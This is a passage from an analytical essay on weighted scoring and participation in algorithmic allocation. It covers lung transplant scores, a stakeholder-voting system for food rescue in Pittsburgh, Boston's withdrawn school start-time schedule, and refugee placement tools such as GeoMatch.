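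The board did not decide quickly after the comment period. OPTN's (2026) agenda for the board's meeting on 20 August listed no vote on the lung score. Under the November resolution, the emergency weights expire in May 2027, twelve months after taking effect, unless the board adopts or replaces them first.

### The pause for other organs

The OPTN began work in 2019 on a single points-based framework for every organ and applied it to lungs first. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) says that, after reviewing out-of-sequence allocation, the agency directed the OPTN to pause related policy development until it had corrected the problem. Before voting on 20 November, board members discussed how the lung change might affect whether the pause was lifted, so the weight for lungs had become tied to the future of the other organs' scores.

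HRSA is also seeking more power to enforce allocation rules. According to HRSA's *July 2026 update* (2026), a planned regulation would let the health secretary enforce certain OPTN policies directly for the first time. This would address the skipping of patients without changing anyone's points, but it would also give the federal government more control over the system.

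## Votes for donors, volunteers, recipients and staff in food rescue

The OPTN asked the public to compare criteria for lungs, but a committee and a board settled the weights. Researchers and 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, tried a more direct method, in which each stakeholder builds a scoring model and the models vote on every decision. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes the system and the year they spent building it. The charity's volunteers drive surplus food from donors such as grocery stores to food pantries, shelters and other non-profit organisations.

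At the time, dispatchers at the charity chose a recipient for each donation by hand, and on a busy day each handled more than 100. They often picked an organisation that was convenient or that they had dealt with recently, so 20% of the organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to spread the food more evenly and send more of it where need was greatest. But donors are often in wealthier areas, so this could mean longer drives for volunteers, and the staff weren't sure how to balance these aims against the extra driving.

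### From judgements to a model

The researchers had already interviewed stakeholders about what makes an allocation fair. They kept the criteria that people mentioned most often and for which they had reliable data:

- travel time between donor and recipient
- the number of clients the recipient serves each month
- access to healthy food in the clients' neighbourhood
- median household income there
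- the poverty rate there
- weeks since the recipient's last donation
- its total donations over the last three months
- whether the food is a common type, such as bread, or an uncommon one, such as meat

Each participant then compared pairs of imaginary recipients. For example, one might be 10 minutes away, in an area with 15% poverty, and have received food last week. The other might be 40 minutes away, in an area with 45% poverty, and have never received any. Participants answered 40 to 50 of these questions in an hour, and 13 participants later answered 50 to 100 more.

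From the answers, software estimated a weighted sum for each person:

score = β₁ × travel time + β₂ × poverty rate + ...

The βs are that person's own weights, and a criterion that counts against a recipient has a negative one. Since people don't answer with perfect consistency, the model treats each choice as partly random. In the version that Procaccia (2026), in *Social Choice and AI*, a lecture by one of the system's designers, sets out, the chance that someone prefers recipient x to recipient y is

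P(x over y) = Φ(score of x − score of y)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives 84%. As in the analysis of the old lung rules, the software then finds the weights that best fit the real answers.

Fifteen participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand, giving points for each criterion. The researchers then showed each of them the handwritten rule and the learned model without saying which was which. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule. For the 14 people with results for both, the learned models correctly predicted an average of 83% of new comparisons and the handwritten rules 78%.

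The priorities people expressed could depend on how they were asked. One employee wrote a rule that favoured poorer areas, but the pairwise questions reminded her of daily operations, and the model trained on her answers prioritised travel time. She liked her own rule because it pushed her to think beyond operations, but she chose the trained model because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

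### The Borda rule

For every donation, each person's model ranks all the eligible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With m options, the option in position k on a voter's list gets m − k points. In an example from Lee and colleagues, one voter ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a. Option b wins with 3 points (1 + 2), ahead of a with 2 (2 + 0) and c with 1 (0 + 1).

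Each voter's points are multiplied by the number of votes that voter has. The next table shows an invented case with three pantries. Each group votes as a block, with the voting weight that the Pittsburgh participants eventually gave it.

| Group | Votes | Ranking | Points for P | Points for Q | Points for R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | P, Q, R | 92 | 46 | 0 |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | R, Q, P | 0 | 24 | 48 |
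| Volunteers | 19 | Q, R, P | 0 | 38 | 19 |
| Donors | 11 | R, Q, P | 0 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | 100 | | 92 | 119 | 89 |

Pantry Q wins, although only the volunteers put it first. If only first choices counted, P would win with the staff's 46 votes. Compromises like Q seem to have done well in the real system too. When participants tried it, the twelve organisations it recommended often included no group's first choice.

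Adding a similar option can easily undo this protection, though. If a fourth pantry opened next door to P and every group ranked it immediately below P, the totals would become 192 for P, 173 for Q, 143 for R and 92 for the new pantry. P, the staff's favourite, would then win because of an option that nobody prefers to it. Job E had a similar effect on the locally rescaled scores in the invented job example. The list in Pittsburgh had up to 380 organisations, many of them presumably near one another.

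Lee and colleagues chose the Borda rule because it is simple and tolerates errors in the models. Procaccia's lecture summarises the theorem behind this tolerance. If two options' Borda scores are far enough apart under people's true rankings, mistakes in predicting those rankings are unlikely to reverse the options' order. However, like the votes in the invented job example, the rankings don't show how strongly a voter prefers one option to another. A strength on one criterion can therefore make up for a weakness on another within each person's model, but the vote combines only the resulting rankings.

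An earlier paper, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), applied the same approach to dilemmas for self-driving cars. Food rescue was a more practical test because the voters were people who worked with the service.

### Who took part

All three of the charity's matching staff took part. The researchers recruited the others through an email to the charity's contacts. The 23 participants, including a couple who built one model together, were 3 staff, 8 people from recipient organisations, 6 volunteers and 6 donors. All but one were white. Of the 16 who answered a survey about themselves, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree, and the average household income was $65,700.

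The recipient organisations ranged from an after-school programme with 20 clients a month to a food pantry with 500, and one was an animal shelter. The people who ate the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that the study was about running the service and that clients generally don't know where their food comes from or how a delivery affects the other parties. The charity also had no contact details for clients, for privacy reasons. Staff of the recipient organisations were supposed to represent the clients' interests.

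There was a real practical obstacle to including clients, but their lack of knowledge is a weaker reason for leaving them out. Clients may know nothing about dispatching, but several of the criteria concern their own circumstances, such as how hard it is to find fresh food nearby. Donors also have little to do with the food once it leaves their doors, which participants treated as a reason to give them fewer votes rather than exclude them. Lee and colleagues planned to include clients in a later version.

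### How they divided the votes

All but one of the participants thought voting weight should depend on a person's role. The researchers averaged the participants' proposals and split each group's share evenly among its models.

| Group | Models | Share of votes | Share per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% |
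| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% |

Thirteen of 15 participants gave the staff the largest share of votes, because the staff manage the operation and know all parts of it. Fourteen, including the donors themselves, put donors last or tied for last. Recipient organisations got a larger share because donations depend on their willingness to accept them, and volunteers did too because they deal with both donors and recipients.

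The staff did not simply award themselves these votes, which counts in the scheme's favour. But the reasons for the division are mostly about who understands the service, and those people are usually the ones already running it. Someone who goes hungry when a delivery goes elsewhere has a lot at stake but little operational knowledge, so dividing votes this way will tend to favour the staff over her even if she takes part.

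The division of votes also gave individual employees a lot of influence. The employee who chose her travel-time model over her poverty-conscious rule had more votes than all six donors together. Four of the donors had dropped out before the session where participants checked their models, so most of the donors' votes came from models their owners had never checked this way.

### Voting weight and voting power

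To see how far voting power can differ from voting weight, suppose each group votes as a block to choose between two recipients. With two options, the Borda rule is an ordinary majority vote, so a side needs more than 50 of the 100 votes, and eight combinations of groups can reach that.

| Groups on the winning side | Votes | Groups that could reverse the result by switching |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, recipients | 70 | Staff, recipients |
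| Staff, volunteers | 65 | Staff, volunteers |
| Staff, donors | 57 | Staff, donors |
| Staff, recipients, volunteers | 89 | Staff |
| Staff, recipients, donors | 81 | Staff |
| Staff, volunteers, donors | 76 | Staff |
| Recipients, volunteers, donors | 54 | Recipients, volunteers, donors |
| All four | 100 | None |

The staff win with any one partner and lose only if the other three groups all vote against them. The last column contains 12 entries, of which the staff have 6 and each other group has 2. The Banzhaf index is a group's share of these entries, so the staff have 50% of the voting power and the other groups have 16.7% each. Recipients hold more than twice as many votes as donors but have the same power. Moving six votes from donors to recipients would not change any group's power, because the staff's 46 votes and the donors' remaining 5 would still make a majority. But moving five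 votes from recipients to the staff would give the staff 51 and leave the other groups with no power.

The index is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, although the British scientist Lionel Penrose had proposed it in 1946. In a 1965 article called "Weighted Voting Doesn't Work", Banzhaf used it to criticize the governing board of Nassau County, New York. In 1964 the board had six members with 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a motion needed 58 of the 115. Any two of the three members with the most votes could pass a motion. The other three could never change the outcome, because even with one of those members they had at most 56 votes. The member for North Hempstead therefore had no voting power despite his 21 votes. The two members with 31 votes both represented the town of Hempstead, and their combined 62 votes decided the outcome whenever they agreed. In 1996, after a court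 had ruled the board unconstitutional, the county replaced it with a legislature of 19 single-member districts.

Each of Nassau's supervisors cast all their votes as a block, but the 23 stakeholder models in Pittsburgh vote separately, and even the three employees disagreed about poverty, income and the size of recipient organisations. If all 23 models voted independently between two options, with each equally likely to choose either, the staff would still have about half of the power. Recipients would have about 21%, volunteers 17% and donors 11%, close to their shares of the votes. The equality between donors and recipients therefore comes from assuming that each group votes as a block, but the staff have a large share of the power under both assumptions.

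Neither assumption is realistic. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) used American and European elections to test the idea that people vote like independent coin flips, and rejected it. Elections in large jurisdictions are close less often than the coin-flip model predicts, so the standard indexes exaggerate the power of voters there. Stakeholders in food rescue also agree on many things. Every group's average model put distance among its top three criteria and favoured recipients in greater need, and a group that agrees with the staff gets what it wants even without any power. Where the groups disagree, the index shows how hard it would be to outvote the staff.

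The best measure of a group's influence would be empirical, as with the influence of a criterion on a university ranking. Lee and colleagues could remove one group's models, rerun the past donations, and count how often the top recommendation changed, but they don't report such a test.

### The test on past donations

They did compare the full system with the charity's dispatchers, on 1,760 donations from 169 donors between March and August 2018.

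| | Dispatchers | Voting system |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations (0 = all recipients get the same number) | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the clients' neighbourhood | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income there | $42,255 | $40,275 |
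| Median distance from donor to recipient (miles) | 6.15 | 5.5 |

The system spread donations far more evenly and sent more of them to poorer areas, yet the median trip was 11% shorter. Choosing recipients at random would have spread donations still more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, but would not have favoured poorer areas.

The system improved both equity and distance, which suggests that the dispatchers were some way from the best available trade-off. That is plausible for people placing 100 donations a day from memory. But the comparison probably overstates the system's advantage. It excluded organisations that were closed or didn't take the type of food, but assumed that the rest would accept any donation, while dispatchers had to find someone who answered the phone and said yes. Spreading donations evenly across organisations also doesn't spread them evenly across people, because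 one organisation may serve 25 times as many clients as another.

The test also can't show whether the votes of donors, volunteers and recipients mattered, because it didn't include a run with the staff's models alone. Staff put most weight on travel time and time since the last donation, and a program that applied those two criteria consistently might have shortened trips and spread the food without the other groups' votes. Those groups weighted the criteria more evenly, including poverty and income, so their votes may explain the shift towards poorer areas.

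### What the charity uses now

By 2019 Lee and colleagues had connected the system to the charity's database and planned to put it into use next. The tool that followed looks quite different. *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, an account by Food Rescue Hero, the software platform that 412 Food Rescue and similar charities use, describes a feature called Suggested Nonprofits. The feature grew out of work with Min Kyung Lee, the lead researcher on WeBuildAI. It first removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, so these two requirements are floors. It then moves organisations up the list if they are close to the donor or haven't had a donation for a while.

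These are the two criteria that the charity's staff had weighted most heavily. The account doesn't mention votes or models of individual stakeholders, and the ranking leaves out food insecurity in the surrounding area, although the research had identified it as important. Food Rescue Hero says the data have geographical gaps, so using them would make the tool work less well for some of its partners. That explanation is reasonable on technical grounds, but the ranking still includes none of the three factors that one volunteer in the study cared about most: food access, income and poverty.

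In spring 2026, Procaccia was still taking all of his results from the 2019 paper, which suggests that nobody has published a field trial of the voting system. The charity has adopted other research software for different jobs. *RescueLens* (Raman, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that has sorted volunteers' comments since May 2025 and shows staff which donors and recipients cause the most problems. The tool gives volunteers another way to be heard, but it doesn't choose who gets the food.

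Suggested Nonprofits may well have made distribution fairer. Hannah Ridge, a director at Food Rescue Hero, reports that deliveries to the quarter of sites receiving the fewest have doubled since the tool launched. Without a comparison group, it is hard to say how much of this the tool caused. Sites with unusually few deliveries in one period tend to get more in the next, and any growth in total donations would also increase their deliveries. Dispatchers also still make the final choice.

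### The objection to participation within fixed options

Critics of participatory design argue that asking people to rank options can lend legitimacy to a system they had no part in choosing. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, use San Francisco's public schools as an example. From 2011, families there ranked the schools they wanted, and an algorithm tried to satisfy their preferences. Only parents with time and a car could visit schools and consider distant ones. A council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, which no ranking of the existing schools could express. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have stayed heavily segregated. Robertson and Salehi call the emphasis on preferences "a facade of democracy". The district voted in 2018 to redesign the system.

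Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation washing". They say short consultations can become a performance when experts ignore what people tell them, and contrast these with long-term partnerships that try to change the structures behind a harm. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, cite the food-rescue system as an example of participation helping to build an algorithm that serves a community. But they quote the planning scholar Sherry Arnstein, who wrote in 1969 that "participation without redistribution of power is an empty and frustrating process" for the powerless. In her view, it lets those in charge claim they considered every side.

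By contrast, all of the participants Lee and colleagues interviewed said that the charity's openness and the inclusion of several groups made the algorithm and the organisation seem fairer and more trustworthy. One volunteer called the process "certainly more fair than somebody sitting at a desk". Eight participants came to view the charity more sympathetically, some because they had learned how hard the decisions were.

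This evidence is thin because it comes from a small group of people who had volunteered, stayed for up to a year and then talked to the researchers who built the system. Nobody asked people who had been left out. More importantly, finding greater trust doesn't rebut the critics, who worry that taking part makes people trust a system whether or not it gives them any power. One participant accepted the Borda rule with the words "I don't know what the alternative way to do it would be". Another thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers.

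Other findings count against the objection. The participants had more say than San Francisco's families, because they set the voting weights themselves and earlier interviews had helped to produce the criteria. Robertson and Salehi recommend this kind of input into a system's parameters, and they accept that combining preferences can build trust where stakeholders have roughly equal power. That condition is doubtful here, since a small pantry needs the charity's food more than the charity needs any one pantry. Seeing the other groups' models also gave people grounds for criticism. The volunteer who cared about food access trusted the charity less after learning that its staff gave her priorities little weight. An employee who had assumed that volunteers wanted short drives learned that many cared just as much about need, and began to question her own weights.

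The participants did not gain lasting control of the scheme. Lee and colleagues distinguish direct participation, in which people's models go straight into the algorithm, from mediated participation, in which designers listen to people and then make the decisions. They built a system with direct participation, but by Food Rescue Hero's account, the tool in use has mediated participation at most. Recipients, volunteers and donors together held 54% of the votes, which counted only as long as the charity chose to run a voting system.

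## School start times in Boston

In December 2017 Boston Public Schools used a weighted sum to set new start times for its 125 schools. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin built the model at MIT and describe it in *From School Buses to Start Times* (2019). Parents, who had no vote on the schedule, protested, and the district dropped it 16 days after the city's school committee had voted for the underlying policy.

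### The schedule Boston already had

School districts often stagger start times so that one bus can serve several schools each morning. In 1990 Boston sorted its schools into three groups, starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, and required the groups to rotate start times every five years. The district never enforced the rotation, and most schools kept their 1990 start times.

The schedule benefited better-off families most. In the district's survey, parents and staff tended to prefer starts between 8:00 and 8:30. According to WGBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017), 10% of white elementary pupils started before 8:00, compared with 27% of Latino and 31% of Black pupils. Bertsimas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between a neighbourhood's household income and the start time of its elementary schools. Poorer high school students were also more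 likely to start before 7:30. Like the old zones for donor lungs, the schedule favoured some people without any stated weights.

The old start times caused other problems. About 74% of high school students started before 8:00. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends 8:30 or later, because changes in the body clock at puberty stop teenagers from falling asleep early. A third of elementary pupils finished after 4:00, and parents told the district that this forced young children to walk home in the dark, as Boston.com reported in *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017).

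### How the model combined the objectives

The district couldn't choose each school's time separately, because moving one school changes which buses are free for the others. The model therefore scored schedules for the whole city. The Dorchester Reporter (2017) described starts every 15 minutes from 7:15 to 9:30. That gives each school ten possible times, so 125 schools have 10¹²⁵ possible schedules.

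Each schedule gets a score for each objective, and the best schedule is the one with the lowest weighted sum of scores. Some objectives are scored one school at a time, for example by adding a penalty for each high school that starts too early. The bus score depends on pairs of trips. A pair scores −1 if a bus can begin the second trip the moment it finishes the first, and the score rises linearly to 0 as the gap grows to a set limit. If the limit were 30 minutes, a gap of 15 minutes would score −0.5. Fairness between two groups of schools can be scored as the squared difference between their average scores.

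No computer can check every schedule, so the software picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for them while holding the other schools' times fixed, and repeats this until the total stops falling.

The district chose both the objectives and the weights. After public meetings and a survey, it settled on later starts for high schools, earlier finishes for elementary schools, priority for schools with many special-needs pupils, and lower bus costs, with the savings going to classrooms. It also wanted to achieve all of these equitably. The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs, and the district picked a schedule that the researchers labelled "Optimal". They have published the formula but not the weights that produced this schedule.

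The model could also have included a penalty for moving a school away from its current time. District officials considered this objective but left it out, which gave it a weight of zero. They told the school committee that they had chosen other goals over "minimizing overall change in the system", according to the law professor Ellen Goodman's *Defining Equity in Algorithmic Change* in The Regulatory Review.

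### How the survey entered, and why it mostly dropped out

The district had asked parents and staff to rate every start time from 7:00 to 9:30 on a scale from 1 to 7. According to Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a presentation to the school committee, 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff replied. The researchers rescaled each person's ratings so that their favourite time scored 1 and their least favourite 0. They then averaged the ratings at each school, giving parents' preferences twice the weight of staff's, a ratio the district chose.

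The rescaling corrected for people who rate everything high or everything low, but it also removed information about how much a time mattered. A parent who rated 8:30 at 7 and 7:15 at 1, because she would lose her job if school started at 7:15, got the same two scores as a parent who rated them 7 and 6. The researchers also added three imaginary parents with the citywide average preferences to every school, so if only three real parents had replied, half of the parents' score would have come from the rest of the city. Response rates were lower at schools with more disadvantaged pupils.

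Bertsimas and colleagues estimate that each extra point on the preference score could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. Parents at the same school also disagreed. At Boston Renaissance, which started at 7:30, only 17% of parents named that time as their favourite, but parents didn't agree on an alternative. The district concluded that every start time would have supporters and critics at every school, so it stopped using the average preference as an objective. The researchers kept a version of it for schools with many special education pupils.

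Disagreement about the best start time was a weak reason to ignore the size of the change. The survey asked parents to rate start times but didn't ask how they felt about changing from the existing one. Parents who prefer different times may still agree that they don't want a two-hour change, since they have arranged jobs and childcare around the existing time.

### What the new schedule would have changed

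The school committee, whose members the mayor appoints, unanimously approved the policy on 6 December. The schedule changed start times at 105 of the 125 schools (84%). Bertsimas and colleagues expected it to free as much as $18 million for classrooms. The table combines their forecasts with the district's figures on race, as WGBH reported them.

| | Old schedule | New schedule |
|---|---|---|
| High school students starting before 8:00 | 74% | 6% |
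| Elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| White elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 10% | Just under 50% |
| Latino elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 27% | Just under 50% |
| Black elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 31% | Just under 50% |

The new schedule nearly closed the racial gap in early elementary starts, but only by giving every group more of them. A fairness objective based on the difference between groups doesn't measure this increase, because the difference is zero when all groups are equally badly off. It is also unclear how much weight fairness had. Superintendent Tommy Chang said the times would be more balanced because race had not been a factor in setting them, whereas the researchers say they worked to make the schedule more equitable.

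People drew opposite conclusions from the district's equity analysis. Goodman reports that about 54% of students in each major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, an improvement for every group. QUEST, a parents' group, objected in *BPS’s Office of Equity statement on start times* that fewer students in every group would start in that hour. Both can be right if Goodman's figure covers all students and QUEST's objection concerns elementary schools. High schools were moving into the popular hour, and elementary schools were moving out of it to free the buses.

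Averages also hid severe cases. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reported that 17 schools would open at least two hours earlier. The Henderson School, which teaches children with serious medical needs alongside other pupils, would have moved from 8:30 to 7:15. One three-year-old there had a feeding tube, travelled with a nurse and needed almost two hours to get ready. The district had promised to protect such schools, and most of the Henderson parents and staff who answered the survey wanted a start between 8:00 and 8:30. But the model counted special needs as one more term in the total, so gains at other schools could offset the harm at Henderson. A floor would have prevented this, since each school had its own list of permitted times and 7:15 could have been left off Henderson's.

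### The protest and the withdrawal

Families saw the new times on the evening of 7 December. By Sunday morning 4,500 people had signed a petition against them, and the number later passed 8,000. On 13 December more than 80 people signed up to speak at a school committee meeting, where parents carried signs reading "Families over algorithms" and "Students are not widgets". Five city councillors asked the district to reconsider. One of them, council president Michelle Wu, said she would vote against the schools' budget if the plan went ahead. She also said no school should have to change its start time by more than an hour from one year to the next.

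Chang first defended the policy as sound and arranged ten more public meetings, but on 22 December he dropped the new start times. In a letter printed in full in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he conceded "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". He left the job six months later.

Bertsimas and colleagues hoped that an algorithm would let leaders decide by "an objective standard agreed upon by the community" instead of by the whims of special interests. The committee had formally adopted such a standard, but it did not bind the councillors who voted on the budget or a mayor answerable to voters. Parents had almost no control over the objectives and weights, but together they could block the result.

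### Disruption or privilege

The plan may have failed because its designers left out what mattered most to families. The Mendell Elementary School would have finished at 1:55 instead of 4:10. A parent who works until 5:00 would have needed about three hours of childcare after school instead of 50 minutes, though less before school. Boston.com reported that one after-school programme charged more than $700 a month for two children, a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line. A single mother of five told the school committee that she already couldn't afford such programmes.

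The district had consulted widely but in general terms. Its count of about 20,000 people engaged included more than 10,000 website views and only about 400 people who had met officials in person. Citizens for Public Schools complained in its *Statement on Boston Public Schools Start Times to Boston School Committee* (2018) that officials never showed parents the actual changes during 18 months of consultation.

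The opposing explanation is that better-off families used political pressure to keep their good start times. Joi Ito, then a professor at MIT, came to favour this view after first opposing the plan. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he recalls that the researchers showed him a photograph of the protesters, nearly all of them white, in a school system where white families make up about 15%. The researchers had also noticed that most critics came from wealthier parts of the city. Families who stood to gain, including many with teenagers, welcomed the plan online but did not organise in the same numbers.

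A photograph of one meeting is limited evidence, since parents with evening shifts or no babysitter are less likely to attend. More importantly, the Boston branch of the NAACP, the country's best-known Black civil rights organisation, called the plan "shameful", arguing that parents of colour were more often in low-wage jobs that they couldn't rearrange around a school day ending before 2:00. After the plan was withdrawn, the branch and Lawyers for Civil Rights said in their *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Re-evaluation of Bell Times* that a test of racial equity must cover more than whether each group gets the same mix of times. They still supported later starts for high schools.

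The researchers couldn't tell whether poorer parents wanted different start times for their younger children, because too few of them answered the survey. So nobody can show that the new schedule was better for poor families by their own standards. The evidence is stronger that it was better for teenagers, who had the worst start times under the old schedule.

The disruption explains why the opposition included both wealthy parents and civil rights groups. Privilege better explains who benefited when the plan was withdrawn, because this kept a schedule that favoured whiter and richer neighbourhoods, whether or not the protesters intended it. Keeping the old times also put some stakeholders ahead of others, but nobody had to publish a list of the schools that were harmed.

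A limit on changes to start times would have met many of the objections, but it would not have been neutral either. Goodman argues in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) that more stability would have meant less equity. Any weight on keeping current times protects whoever already has good ones. Wu's proposal was milder than a permanent limit, because a school could still have moved from 9:30 to 7:15 in three yearly steps. That would have given parents time to rearrange their work, but it would have left some teenagers with early starts for longer.

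### What happened afterwards

Boston kept the bus routes from the researchers' routing software. These routes put far fewer demands on families than new start times did. The software could serve the old start times with 530 buses instead of 650, and the district removed 50 in 2017, saving about $5 million a year without lengthening the average ride. In August 2019 Route Fifty reported that staff were still adjusting the software's routes by hand and dealing with drivers, principals and parents.

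Chang had promised a new schedule for later years, but the start times were still on hold in 2019. According to *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, San Francisco became the first American district to change its start times through optimisation, in 2021. Delarue and Martin worked on that project too, and gave officials a spreadsheet that let them tick constraints and compare good schedules themselves. All 133 schools got new times, and the district saved more than $5 million a year on buses. In a survey a year later, a majority of elementary school parents and staff seemed to approve, according to an article by UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches.

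Delarue credits the greater involvement of people who knew the district, which is plausible, but San Francisco also had advantages that Boston lacked. A new state law required later starts for older pupils, so officials couldn't return to the old schedule indefinitely. They also chose the new times while classes were online because of the pandemic, when families had fewer school-day routines to give up.

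## Placing refugees by predicted employment and by choice

Governments that spread refugees around a country usually don't ask them where they want to live. Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller (2019) explain in *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching* that most governments place refugees according to capacity or fixed regional shares. Governments are reluctant to let refugees choose freely because they fear crowding in some regions and the growth of ethnic enclaves. They usually measure success by early employment, which also saves them money. A refugee may want a job too, but she may care more about living near relatives.

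The placement can be hard to undo. In Switzerland in 2018, refugees could work only in the canton (region) the authorities had assigned them to, according to Swissinfo's *Researchers say algorithms could help match refugees to jobs*.

### How outcome-based placement works

Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues (2018), in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*, proposed placing refugees where they are most likely to find work. A model first learns from the records of earlier refugees how characteristics such as age, education and country of origin went together with employment in each place. It then predicts every newcomer's chance of work in every place. An optimiser searches for the assignment with the highest total

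g₁(place of person 1) + g₂(place of person 2) + ... + gₙ(place of person n)

without sending any place more people than it has room for. Here g₁ is the first person's predicted chance of work in the place she gets, and so on.

The method raises predicted employment when people differ in how much a place helps them. For example, a French speaker may benefit more than others from a French-speaking canton. If a town improves everyone's chances equally, the method can't use that to raise the total, because somebody still has to go to the other towns.

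Families go to one place together, so analysts must combine their members' chances of finding work. Acharya and colleagues averaged them. The Dutch version of GeoMatch, a placement tool built on this research, uses the chance that at least one member finds work. Suppose a husband has a 60% chance in the first town and his wife 10%, while in the second he has 50% and she has 25%. The second town has the higher average, 37.5% to 35%, but the first has the higher chance that at least one of them finds work, 64% to 62.5% if their chances are independent. The choice of formula determines how much the wife's prospects count.

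Refugees also arrive over time, and a place given to one family is no longer available to the next. The Dutch software therefore simulates future arrivals. It scores each option on the family's chance of work, the effect on later refugees' opportunities, and whether the region has too many or too few people.

### Estimated gains and real trials

The Immigration Policy Lab at Stanford University and ETH Zurich, which developed the method, reported that it could raise refugees' employment by 40 to 70% in historical data from the United States and Switzerland. These are relative gains, and the estimated Swiss rise was from 15% to 26%, or 11 percentage points. Such estimates rely on predictions of refugees' employment in places where they never lived, and an optimiser tends to pick placements for which the model overestimates employment.

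A trial avoids this problem by following people after they move. The Immigration Policy Lab (2018) announced a Swiss trial that would place 1,000 people with the algorithm's guidance and 1,000 at random, with officials making the final decision in each case. *GeoMatch*, an undated project page from the Global Compact on Refugees, describes a Swiss pilot that began in 2020 and covered more than 1,000 families. According to the page, the results had to wait because the tool aims to improve employment over three years. From 2023, the Lutheran Immigration and Refugee Service in the United States used the tool to recommend placements for more than 1,600 refugees. When the page was written, the developers were running a randomised trial alongside each use of the tool and were still collecting outcome data. Such trials can provide much better evidence than the simulations, but a trial that judges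 placements by employment does not show whether people wanted to live in those places.

The Dutch reception agency, COA, started its GeoMatch project in 2021 and moved to a trial phase in 2025. In *GeoMatch/MisMatch*, Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues (2026) examined 35 documents about the project that they and the journalism group Follow the Money had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. COA aimed to raise refugees' employment in the first year by four percentage points, an increase of a third, which implies a starting rate of about 12%. In *Woo-verzoek GeoMatch*, Schot (2025), one of the journalists, asked COA for the design of the randomised trial behind the pilot, including its criteria for stopping.

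In the Dutch procedure, an employee interviews the refugee and then sees three regions that the software suggests. The employee can add up to three more, and a different official chooses from the full list. COA promises in its project plan to take account of preferences, but the refugee has no direct say in the final choice, and the official can override her wish to live near relatives or friends. Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country* reports that the agency intends to use the system on a large scale.

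Other European projects have tried matching too. *Transition to Stability* (Celeste, Ertl and colleagues, 2025) followed up a project that used an algorithm to match 78 Ukrainians in Poland with six German cities in 2023. *“Match’In” Pilot Project* (FAU Erlangen-Nuremberg, 2025) describes four years of work with partners in four German federal states on placements that suit both the people seeking protection and the local authorities.

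### A minimum for employment, then choice

Acharya and colleagues designed a procedure that gives refugees a choice but limits how far their choices can lower employment. They call it a constrained priority mechanism.

1. The authority sets a minimum for the average predicted chance of work, and the computer checks that some assignment can reach it.
2. Each family ranks the places it cares about, and may treat the rest as equally bad. The computer puts the families in a random order.
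3. When a family's turn comes, the computer takes the highest place on its list that still has room. It adds together the predicted chances of the families already placed, this family's chance in that place, and the best total that everyone else could still achieve. It divides the sum by the number of families.
4. If the result is at least the minimum, the family gets the place. Otherwise the computer tries the next place on the list.
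5. A family with no acceptable place on its list goes on hold. At the end, the computer assigns all the families on hold so as to maximise employment.

Suppose three people are waiting for three towns with room for one person each, and the authority sets a minimum of 45%.

| | Chance of work in X | In Y | In Z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 30% | 50% | 70% | X, Y, Z |
| Bilal | 40% | 60% | 50% | Z, Y, X |
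| Celine | 50% | 40% | 60% | Y, Z, X |

Amina goes first and asks for X. The best plan for the others is then to send Bilal to Y and Celine to Z, for an average of (30 + 60 + 60) / 3 = 50%. That is above the minimum, so she gets X. Bilal asks for Z. Celine would then have to take Y, and the average would be (30 + 50 + 40) / 3 = 40%, which is below the minimum, so he can't have Z. His second choice, Y, keeps the average at 50%, so he gets it and Celine gets Z.

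| Rule | Amina | Bilal | Celine | Average chance of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice in turn, no minimum | X (1st choice) | Z (1st) | Y (1st) | 40% |
| Choice in turn, minimum of 45% | X (1st) | Y (2nd) | Z (2nd) | 50% |
| Highest employment | Z (3rd) | Y (2nd) | X (3rd) | 60% |

Nobody can gain by lying about their preferences, because a person's ranking does not affect her place in the queue or which towns are available when her turn comes, and she gets the available town she ranked highest. The result is also efficient within the limit, meaning no other assignment that meets the minimum would give one person a town she prefers without giving someone else a town they like less.

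But the order of the queue can matter a lot. If Celine went first, she would get Y, and the minimum would then force both Amina and Bilal into their last choices. In simulations with 100 people, Acharya and colleagues found that the share who got one of their top three places was typically 13 percentage points higher under the best order than under the worst.

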